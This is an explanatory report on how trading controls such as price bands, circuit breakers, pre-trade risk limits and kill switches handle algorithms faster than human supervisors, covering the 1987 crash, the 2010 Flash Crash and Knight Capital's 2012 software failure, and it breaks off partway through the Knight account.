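# Regulating algorithmic trading that acts faster than human supervisors can respond

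## How automated trading works and where controls can be placed

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when, at what price or in what size to send orders. The term covers both a pension fund's program that spreads one large purchase over an afternoon and the programs of high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms that trade very often, hold positions briefly and compete on speed. Most US share trading now uses such programs. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) puts the algorithmic share at 92% of stock volume in 2019.

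No supervisor can approve such orders one at a time. Regulators and exchanges instead rely on automatic limits and pauses, switches that cut a firm off, and records that investigators can read later. Much of the present US system dates from the years after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within the hour. People outside finance have begun to study these controls because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, can also act faster than anyone can check them. An agent can also out-think its overseer, so that its actions would puzzle a person even with time to study them. Exchanges built their controls to deal with speed, and how far they help with this second problem is an open question.

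### The order book

A trading venue is an exchange or other system that matches buy and sell orders. For each security it keeps an order book, the list of waiting orders at each price. Most of these are limit orders, which specify the worst price the sender will accept and wait in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order specifies only a quantity, and the venue fills it at once at the best prices available. A stop-loss order stays inactive until the price falls to a chosen trigger, then usually becomes a market order to sell.

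Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Sellers' price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 200 | $50.02 | 300 |
| $49.99 | 300 | $50.03 | 400 |
| $49.95 | 300 | $50.05 | 500 |
| $49.80 | 200 | $50.20 | 200 |
| $49.50 | 1,000 | $50.40 | 900 |

A market order to sell 1,200 shares arrives. The first 200 sell at $50.00, the next 300 at $49.99, 300 at $49.95, 200 at $49.80 and the last 200 at $49.50. The seller receives $59,842, or about $49.87 a share, slightly less than the displayed price of $50.00. But the last traded price has dropped by 1%, and other programs react to that price. A stop-loss order to sell 1,000 shares with a trigger of $49.60 would now become a market order. It would sell 800 shares to the remaining bids at $49.50 and the other 200 to whatever lower bids remain.

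If buyers had wanted 1,200 shares at $50.00, the same order would not have moved the price. The difference is liquidity, the ability to trade quickly and in large volume without much effect on the price. This definition comes from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the US Treasury and the main financial regulators.

Much of a market's liquidity comes from market makers, firms that post a buying price and a slightly higher selling price and earn the difference. Their main risk is an out-of-date quote. When news changes what a share is worth, a market maker has to race to cancel its old orders before a faster firm trades against them. When it is unsure, it may cancel everything, leaving few orders for others to trade against. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, could observe these races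 directly because their exchange data included failed as well as successful attempts to trade or cancel. Each share in London's FTSE 100 index saw about one race a minute, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

### Machine time and human time

Exchanges now publish reaction times in nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports the time between a price update and a firm's order in response on Eurex, the group's derivatives exchange. For the most active products, around ten firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds. The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 of those, so the firms' part is at most 43. Hardware can be faster in laboratory conditions. A-Team Insight's *Exegy and AMD Achieve Record-Breaking Tick-to-Trade Latency in STAC-T0 Benchmark* reports 13.9 nanoseconds between receiving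 market data and sending an order, but that benchmark times the network path, and a program that calculates more will take longer.

The fastest firms start responding to a market update before they have read it. The price and quantity in a Eurex update can arrive 100 nanoseconds after its first bit, so a firm may begin transmitting an order as soon as the update starts to arrive, read the rest while transmitting, and redirect the message to a discard address if the update gives it no reason to trade. One variant of this practice led to a court case. According to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, the court rejected the complaint on procedural grounds, and Eurex then set a technical rule change for 20 April 2026 that some in the market regard as a ban.

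People react tens of thousands of times more slowly than the fastest automated traders. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which 1,469 adults pressed a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delay, and about 131 of those were spent detecting the image. One of the fastest firms on Eurex could in principle react 75,000 times in succession in 213 milliseconds.

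That experiment understates how long a supervisor would take to respond, since the participants knew what was coming and had a finger on the button. Understanding a problem takes longer. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) cites a figure of about 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster merely to realise that she is in trouble. A supervisor faced with a misbehaving program must also find out which program it is, whether it is really at fault and whether stopping it would leave the firm with a dangerous half-finished position. No laboratory figure exists for how long that takes. The first US rules for market-wide halts, adopted in 1988, provided for a pause of an hour, which gives a rough idea of how much time the exchanges thought people needed.

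Some price movements start and finish before a human can react. *Financial black swans* counted 18,520 extreme jumps in US share prices between 2006 and 2011 and argued that markets had entered an all-machine phase, with crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds. Using a common industry definition, Henrichs and colleagues later counted price moves of more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds. Among 100 heavily traded US shares, they found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on 28 January, when short sellers rushing to buy back shares caused wild swings in some prices. Without that day, the 2021 count is 969, still well above 2014, though the lists of shares for the two years are not identical.

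The cause of these jumps is in dispute. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that one market order accounted for most of the movement in at least 60% of the cases they studied, much as in the example above. This is a simpler mechanism than the obvious suspicion, that fast programs set one another off. Henrichs and colleagues reached a similar view from the later data. The biggest jumps went with small trading volumes, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened just beforehand, which suggests that cancelled orders had emptied the order book. They lacked full order-book records, so this evidence is indirect. On their account, a human trader could set off such an event as easily as a program could, but no human could step in to stop it. In a quarter of the cases that Braun and colleagues examined, the price had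 almost recovered after one further trade.

### Where controls act on an order

To work at this speed, a control must already be in place along the order's path when the order is created. Five kinds of control recur in the cases that follow.

| Control | Where it acts | Who owns it | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk limit | Between the program and the venue | The broker, or a trading firm with its own direct access | No for a hard block; a soft block leaves the choice to a person |
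| Kill switch | On all of one trader's or firm's orders | The firm, its broker or the venue | Usually yes |
| Price band | At the venue, on one security | The venue, often under common rules | No |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | On every venue at once | The exchanges jointly, under rules the regulator approves | No, but people are meant to use the pause |
| Audit trail | After the event | Brokers and venues keep it; regulators read it | Yes, later |

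An order to sell 1,200 shares goes from a fund's program to its broker, whose computers check it against limits on size, price and total exposure. If the order breaks a limit, a hard block keeps it from reaching the venue and cannot be overridden by the person placing the order, while a soft block only produces a warning, which that person can dismiss. Both depend on the limits people choose, and a limit set too high can let harmful orders through.

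A kill switch cancels the waiting orders of a trader or firm and stops it from sending new ones. Some systems trigger it automatically, for instance when a firm's connection drops, but a person usually has to decide to use it. It is then subject to all the human delays described above, and is useful for ending trouble that has already begun. It does not undo completed trades, so the firm is left with the resulting positions.

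The venue checks the order against a price band, a moving range outside which trades may not take place. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes the version used at the large Chicago futures exchange, where computers reject orders priced too far above or below the last price. In the example, a floor of $49.70 would have let the first 1,000 shares trade but stopped the last 200 from trading at $49.50. Because the band moves with the market, it can fail to stop a fall made of many small steps. CME therefore adds a second check, velocity logic, which compares the highest and lowest prices over a very short window and briefly suspends the market if they are too far apart. Over longer windows it uses circuit breakers, such as a two-minute halt when an energy or metals price moves 10% within an hour.

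A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares when an index falls by a set percentage. Connault (2020), in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, traced the US mechanism. An index company calculates the S&P 500 once a second, and central data processors compare it with the threshold and notify the exchanges if it has been reached. Each share's listing exchange then stops trading in it and reports back to the processors, which pass the message to the other venues so that they stop too. No person intervenes, but the process still takes time. On 9 March 2020, one exchange matched a trade in eBay more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, the share's listing exchange, had halted it. Connault notes that "computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction"; the pause is that long for people's benefit.

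The audit trail is a time-stamped record of orders and trades. Investigators can use it to reconstruct events that nobody could follow as they happened. It does not block any orders or trades, but traders who expect investigators to review their activity may behave better.

### The 1987 crash and the first circuit breakers

Market-wide halts are much older than nanosecond trading. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. President Reagan appointed an inquiry led by the banker Nicholas Brady. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced much of the selling to portfolio insurance, a strategy under which large investors tried to limit their losses by selling automatically as prices fell, at whatever price they could get. That day three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and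 three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in index futures, which are contracts on the future level of a share index. Other traders expected these sales and sold first, which pushed prices down and made the insurers sell more.

These investors had assumed that the market could absorb their sales. It might have done so for any one of them, but it could not when everyone sold at once. The Task Force called this an "illusion of liquidity". About 3% of US shares changed hands over the four trading days to 19 October, and the value of all shares fell by roughly $1 trillion.

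By the next day the markets were close to stopping on their own. The New York Stock Exchange's order system had clogged, phone lines had jammed, and trading had stopped in individual shares and whole options markets with no coordination. The Task Force argued from this experience that markets would stop in a violent fall anyway, and that a halt agreed in advance was better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A pause would let firms check who was still solvent, give buyers time to notice low prices, and remind investors that they could not all sell at once. The Task Force accepted that a halt could trap people who wanted to sell. It also asked for records showing each trade, its time and the final customer, since the stock exchanges' systems identified only the brokers.

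The exchanges introduced circuit breakers in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12%, stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, later wrote in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) that one purpose was to give market participants a reasonable chance to notice a dramatic fall and respond to it. The New York exchange also adopted a rule for program trading only, known as the sidecar. When index futures fell 12 points, computer-sent program orders went into a separate file for five minutes, and floor dealers learned of any imbalance between buyers and sellers. The sidecar took effect 37 times in 1997, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, and the orders in it never showed an imbalance large enough to justify halting trading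 in a share.

The 1988 thresholds for halting trading were set in points, so they shrank in percentage terms as the market rose. Even after an increase to 350 and 550 points, the first halt came on 27 October 1997 with the Dow down only 4.54%. Most firms waited out the half hour. When trading resumed, large shares fell at 0.10% a minute, against 0.03% before the halt, and within 24 minutes the market hit the second threshold and closed for the day. Almost every firm that the SEC staff interviewed blamed a magnet effect, the tendency of traders to sell sooner as a halt approaches, which brings the halt on. The price record only partly supports this explanation, because the fall did not steadily speed up as the threshold drew near. Firms that traded by quantitative model reported no such rush to sell, because their models did not include the possibility of a halt and nobody could rewrite them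 in an afternoon. In April 1998 the exchanges moved the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, with the point values recalculated every quarter.

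## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second pause

The 10%, 20% and 30% thresholds for halting trading were still in force on 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next ten. None of the thresholds triggered a halt. The start of the recovery coincided with a five-second pause in trading of a single futures contract in Chicago.

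The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published the fullest account in a joint report on 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the report's summary almost in full.

### The selling program

The crash began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day, and traded only on CME's electronic platform, Globex.

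Prices had been falling since the morning on fears about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow was down about 2.5%. Buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further falls. The staffs did not name the company. Many in the market blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said it had not intentionally disrupted trading.

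The company chose an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It could instead have sold the contracts in a block through a dealer or had a trader enter the orders by hand. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with several algorithms that accounted for price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

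Tying sales to volume is less cautious than it looks. One more seller should matter less in a busy market, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. If an HFT buys a contract from the program and resells it to another HFT, the volume doubles even though nobody has agreed to hold the contract for more than a few seconds.

A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* more times within the same minute. The program's sales in minute *t* are then

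s(t) = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + k) × s(t−1)]

With no reselling, sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales they settle at about 1,960, and with eight at about 4,740. Above roughly ten resales, sales per minute keep growing until the order runs out.

Actual volume rose steeply. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives the number of contracts traded in each five-minute period, which is enough to estimate the program's quota.

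| Five minutes from | E-mini contracts traded | 9% of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | 73,880 | 6,649 |
| 2:35 p.m. | 161,723 | 14,555 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 247,653 | 22,289 |
| 2:45 p.m. | 276,094 | 24,848 |

The program started two minutes into the first period and lagged the market by a minute, so it actually sold somewhat fewer contracts, about 35,000 by 2:45 p.m. Even so, its target rate more than tripled within 15 minutes while the price was falling.

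### From 2:41 p.m. to the low

The first buyers were HFTs and other short-term dealers, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the E-mini and immediately sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. Their sales spread the selling to the stock market.

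The high-frequency traders had built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 through 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the selling program for the same buyers. The E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

With too few other buyers left, the HFTs began trading mainly with one another, which the staff report compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Gregg Berman, who led the SEC's side of the inquiry, said that buy orders had fallen from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to 15,000 at 2:40 p.m. About five minutes later, roughly 1,000 remained, less than 1% of the morning's depth.

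The program was the largest seller, but many others were selling too. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and investors who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders and arbitrageurs had to absorb the other 30,000.

In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), CME's executive chairman gave Congress an order-by-order account of the last second before the pause. At 2:45:27 the E-mini, the world's most important share-index future, stood just under 1,070. Several sellers pushed it down to 1,062, where a stop order to sell 150 contracts became active and took the price to 1,058.25. That set off a second stop order for 150 contracts, which took it to 1,056. Sales of 1,100 contracts had lowered the price by 1.2% in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally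 0.25 points, had reached 6.5.

### How Stop Logic works

CME's Stop Logic was a three-step safeguard against stop orders triggering one another. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the exchange first developed it for thinly traded contracts during overnight sessions.

1. **Trigger.** When a trade activates waiting stop orders, the exchange's matching engine checks how far those orders would move the price. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points in either direction, or about 0.6%. This was also the range within which CME would normally refuse to cancel a trade.
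2. **Reserve state.** If the orders would go beyond the limit, the engine stops matching. In the E-mini this lasted five seconds during the day and ten at night. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The engine also refuses new market orders.
3. **Reopening auction.** The engine then runs the same auction that opens each trading day. It sets a single starting price from the orders it has collected, and normal matching resumes.

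No person takes part in the decision to pause trading. The trigger is also narrow, because it depends on a chain of stop orders rather than the size of the fall. The E-mini had dropped by more than 5% in four and a half minutes without setting it off. CME's moving price band, 12 points either side of the last price, had not stopped the fall either.

Stop Logic paused E-mini trading at 2:45:28 p.m. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 at 1,056.75, just above the low. The E-mini reached 1,097 within about three minutes and 1,118 by 2:53 p.m. The program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., so it sold roughly half of its contracts into a rising market.

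### Shares without a common pause

The worst falls in individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Each share traded on many venues, and no rule paused trading in an individual share across all of them. But trading firms had their own pauses, which stopped their programs when prices moved beyond set limits so that staff could assess the situation. According to the staff report, many of these pauses took effect at about 2:45 p.m.

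People at each firm then had to decide whether to resume. They did not know whether the prices were real or a data fault, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, or whether there had been some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Berman summarised the interviews by saying that firms could not trade if the data were wrong, and did not necessarily want to even if they were right. Some firms returned with less attractive prices, and many withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of their usual shares.

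Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors. Once the genuine buy orders had run out, these orders traded against stub quotes, which were prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers posted when they did not want to trade but had a duty to quote both a buying and a selling price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, was down 23% a minute before it reached its low, which was a fall of 36%. Berman found it hard to explain why the entire market could not produce $25 million to buy the stock at the 23% discount.

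The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed or paused trading in a volatile share, but only on that exchange. According to CME Group, it took effect in Accenture shares at 2:46:10, orders moved to venues with fewer buyers, and the price reached one cent 104 seconds later. Evidence is mixed on whether these local pauses made the crash worse. The firms Berman's team interviewed said the pauses had not stopped them from trading, and some observers thought the pauses had attracted buyers. However, the pauses clearly did not protect a share on other venues.

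Roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all of these trades.

This left out many investors who had sold at bad prices. The trade data in the CFTC and SEC preliminary findings show about 87,000 sales, worth about $656 million, at prices between 10% and 60% below the 2:40 p.m. level. The exchanges did not cancel these sales. Firms also complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60% line after the event and by an opaque process. This uncertainty discourages buyers in a crash, because a firm that buys a share cheaply and sells it on may find that the exchange has cancelled the purchase and left it owing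 shares it does not have. CME had published its range in advance and cancelled no E-mini trades. The SEC approved clearer cancellation rules in September 2010. By then the exchanges were already testing five-minute pauses for single shares, the forerunners of today's price bands.

### Why the market-wide circuit breaker did not fire

The market-wide halt depended on the time of day as well as on how far prices had fallen. After the early close of October 1997, regulators wanted the market to be able to close normally even if prices fell sharply late in the day. The rules in force in 2010 were as follows.

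| Fall in the Dow | Before 1:00 p.m. | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | From 2:30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | 2 hours | 1 hour | Rest of day | Rest of day |
| 30% | Rest of day | Rest of day | Rest of day | Rest of day |

At its lowest, the Dow stood at 9,872.57, 9.2% below the previous day's close and just short of the 10% threshold. A 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that rule had stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund's program started selling. Only a 20% fall would have halted trading, and it would have closed the market for the day.

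If the 10% rule had still applied and the Dow had fallen slightly further, trading would have halted. The halt would have prevented many of the one-cent trades, but it would also have shut the whole market for at least half an hour just as the index was about to recover.

### What the high-frequency traders did

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), provides the most detailed evidence on HFTs. It uses CME's audit trail for the E-mini from 3 to 6 May, which identifies the accounts on both sides of every trade, to study more than 15,000 accounts before and during the crash.

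The E-mini has no official market makers, so the researchers first had to identify which accounts belonged to short-term dealers. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, ended those days with an average net position of no more than 5% of its trading volume, and kept its holdings close to that level from minute to minute. The researchers classed the 16 most active of these accounts as HFTs and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. They used only the days before the crash to set these categories, so that an account that traded differently on 6 May would stay in its group and the change would be visible.

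They then estimated how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ βᵢΔp(t−i) + ε(t), for i = 0 to 20

Here *y* is the group's net holding, *p* is the price, Δ means the change since the previous second and ε is the unexplained remainder. The β coefficients show whether the group tends to buy or sell when prices rise, in the same second and over the next 20 seconds. On the three normal days, HFTs bought as prices rose and sold as they fell, while market makers did the opposite in the same second.

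The main test was whether these coefficients changed between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May. For HFTs, only one price coefficient changed significantly, and a joint test found no significant change in the pattern. The market makers' pattern did change. They kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause, whereas the HFTs sold about 2,000 of theirs shortly before the pause.

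HFTs also kept to their usual limits. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the fund was selling 75,000. Keeping holdings small was a sensible way for each firm to control its own risk, but together the firms could absorb only a fraction of the gap between long-term selling and buying.

Even without any change, the behaviour of HFTs could speed up a fall in an almost empty market, because on normal days they already tended to trade just ahead of price moves. They accounted for about 34% of the orders that sold immediately at the best buying price, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold that way before that price dropped. The data also contain only completed trades, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not see whether HFTs had withdrawn by cancelling their waiting orders.

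### The dispute over causes

Within days of the crash, CME Group denied that its market was at fault. It argued that E-mini trading had been orderly, that HFTs may have supported prices, and that the most likely cause was the inconsistent rules across stock exchanges. Duffy pointed out that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had stayed at its minimum for most of the hour. He added that without the futures market, the selling would have moved to another market, possibly a less liquid one.

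CME had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the full order book undermines its main evidence. Berman explained that orders near the current price remained stable for most of the afternoon, which kept the gap narrow, while orders further away disappeared. Traders could not easily have noticed, because Globex displayed only the orders within ten price steps of the last trade, about 0.2% on either side. In the SEC's data, the shortage of buyers in the stock market also came after the one in the E-mini. CME's complaint about the stock exchanges is stronger as an explanation for the one-cent trades, which came later.

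The selling program's role is less certain. It accounted for only about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, its sales did not closely match the price falls, and traders had carried out hedges of similar size before without a crash. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program had always waited for buyers to come to it rather than selling aggressively. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official findings had not convinced everyone in the business.

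Berman replied that the program had done its damage indirectly, by changing how HFTs and other dealers behaved, and that this took a few minutes to work through the market. That would explain the poor match between the program's sales and the price, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Kirilenko and colleagues do not provide a fully independent check, since the official account of the E-mini drew on an early version of their paper and several of them had worked for the CFTC.

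Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), put more weight on arbitrage. They studied the program's trades and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which contradicts Nanex. In normal times, arbitrageurs connect a large seller to buyers in other markets by buying from the seller and quickly reselling elsewhere (Menkveld 2017). If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in one market, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them. The sign of such a breakdown is an unusually large gap between the prices of the E-mini and SPY, which arbitrage normally keeps close together.

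Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". It fits poorly with the official interviews, in which arbitrage firms said they were still buying the E-mini and selling shares during the steepest part of the fall. They may have been doing so on too small a scale. The two explanations are compatible, since a large sale does more damage when it cannot spread to other markets, but they point to different remedies, better-designed selling programs in one case and stronger links between markets in the other.

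Berman found no sign that HFTs in the stock market had started the wave of selling, but he also rejected the view that they had steadied prices. A group of 17 HFT firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the value traded, about the same as on other days. They took as much liquidity as they provided, and in the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m. they became net aggressive sellers along with everyone else. Another suspect emerged only in 2015, when US authorities accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of placing deceptive E-mini orders on the day of the crash.

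### Did the pause cause the recovery?

CME Group wrote that Stop Logic had "worked very well", and the official report cited it as proof that a pause can restore an orderly market. The timing fits, since the E-mini fell 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the pause and started rising after it.

The pause could plausibly have stopped the fall in prices. Two small stop orders had just moved the price by about six points, others were waiting, and hardly any buy orders were left to absorb them. Stopping trading for five seconds kept the next stop order from executing and gave buyers time to arrive. According to the staff report, buying interest increased and selling pressure eased during the pause. The big seller's program still had about half of its order left, so its completion does not explain the recovery.

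Duffy compared the E-mini with individual shares, which had no such safeguard and kept falling for minutes. These shares are the nearest thing to a control group, but not a very good one, because many of them had a different problem. Their market makers had withdrawn, and there were stub quotes at the bottom of their order books. The shares also recovered without a common pause, most of them by about 3:00 p.m. SPY had no pause of its own and turned at almost the same moment as the E-mini. Arbitrage may have passed on the benefit of the E-mini's pause, but buyers may equally have been returning to both markets anyway.

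Duffy's account of the final second raises a further doubt. He said that several firms had started buying again at 1,056 and absorbed the selling, and that the price had begun to rise from its low, before he described the market entering the reserve state. If events happened in that order, the recovery began just before the pause. A rebound was also likely without the pause, because Stop Logic takes effect when a few orders are about to push the price a long way through a thin book, and the research on mini flash crashes found that prices often recover from such moves on their own.

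One event is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Stop Logic also paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, and comparing all such pauses with similar falls that narrowly missed the trigger would be a much better test. On 6 May, the pause probably prevented a deeper fall in the E-mini and may have made the recovery start sooner, but it is much less certain that prices would have stayed down without it.

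Five seconds is ample time for trading programs to react, but hardly enough for people to work out why a market has fallen by 5%. The staff report listed the chance for algorithms to reset their parameters among the benefits of a pause. If Stop Logic helped, it was therefore probably mostly by giving programs time to adjust, though a few traders who were already watching and ready to buy may have responded too. In the stock market, where firms had switched off their programs and waited for people to check the data, prices took about a quarter of an hour to return to normal.

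## Knight Capital in 2012 and the US rule on pre-trade limits

Stop Logic paused the E-mini only after orders had reached the exchange and moved the price. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule meant to catch faulty orders before they leave the broker. Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, applies to every broker that can send orders directly to a US stock exchange or an alternative trading system (a venue that matches orders without being a registered exchange). The SEC had proposed it in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, because of the way some brokers let their customers trade.

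Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, and each order carries an identifier that shows which member is responsible for it. Some brokers let hedge funds and other fast traders use their identifiers to send orders to the exchange without going through the broker's systems. In the most extreme form, known as naked access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, and the broker was legally responsible for trades it might not know about. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the final rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

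### What a broker has to check

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) lists the kinds of order that a broker's controls must be able to block.

| Check | Example of an order to block |
|---|---|
| Credit or capital | One that would take a customer past its credit limit, or the broker's own trading past its capital limit |
| Price and size | One to buy 2 shares at $2,000, from someone who meant 2,000 shares at $2 |
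| Repetition | A duplicate of an order already sent |
| Trading rules | One in a share whose trading the exchange has halted |
| Permission | One from an unauthorised person, or in a security that the customer may not trade |

The broker's computers must make these checks before sending the order. Surveillance staff must also receive an immediate report of every trade. European rules now require similar controls.

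Credit and capital limits apply to all the orders a firm has sent, including those that have not yet traded, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the first reports of its trades come back. A broker that gives a customer a $1 million credit limit across five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 on each, but may not raise one limit because another is unused. Active traders objected that they cancel most of their orders, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate their risk. The SEC therefore let brokers discount waiting orders according to how likely they are to trade, provided they keep checking the accuracy of their estimates.

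The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed" but leaves each broker to set the actual limits to suit its business. A broker for small investors needs different limits from one that serves high-frequency traders, but this freedom also lets a broker set its limits too high.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the checks on its own orders would be policing itself. Fast traders have an incentive to keep the checks to a minimum, since every check takes time. One commenter warned that the delay from an independent system could destroy the business model of some trading arrangements. A broker may buy its software from an independent supplier or use tools that an exchange provides, but it may not simply take the supplier's word that the system works. Only the broker may decide to change the settings, though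 customers can add stricter limits. A customer that is a registered broker can take over some of the regulatory checks that depend on knowing the final investor, but the broker with market access remains responsible.

Several commenters wanted exchanges, rather than brokers, to make some of the checks, so that the same checks would apply to every order on an exchange. The SEC welcomed exchange controls as an addition but kept the main responsibility with brokers.

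The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed how well they work. Some commenters asked for a chief risk officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC refused because it wanted the most senior manager to be responsible for controls that would need regular updates as markets and the firm's business changed.

### The missing code

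Most of the rule applied from July 2011. Just over a year later, Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of one of its systems. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's system, SMARS, was an automatic router that took in customers' orders ("parent orders") and sent out one or more smaller "child orders" to fill each of them. SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could still send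 child orders, but it would not stop when the parent order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August, four weeks after the SEC approved it. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To activate the new code, Knight reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code.

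Knight began copying the code to its eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

### The morning of 1 August 2012

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Knight had almost an hour and a half after the first email to find the fault before it could do any harm.

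After the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

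At the market open, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account known internally as the 33 Account, where the unexplained trades were collecting. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the unexplained trades had come from.

Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades had taken place and relied entirely on a person to notice a problem. It produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not show the limits for each account, so the person watching had to know those limits already. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and displayed inaccurate figures. The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the account to any control that could stop orders.

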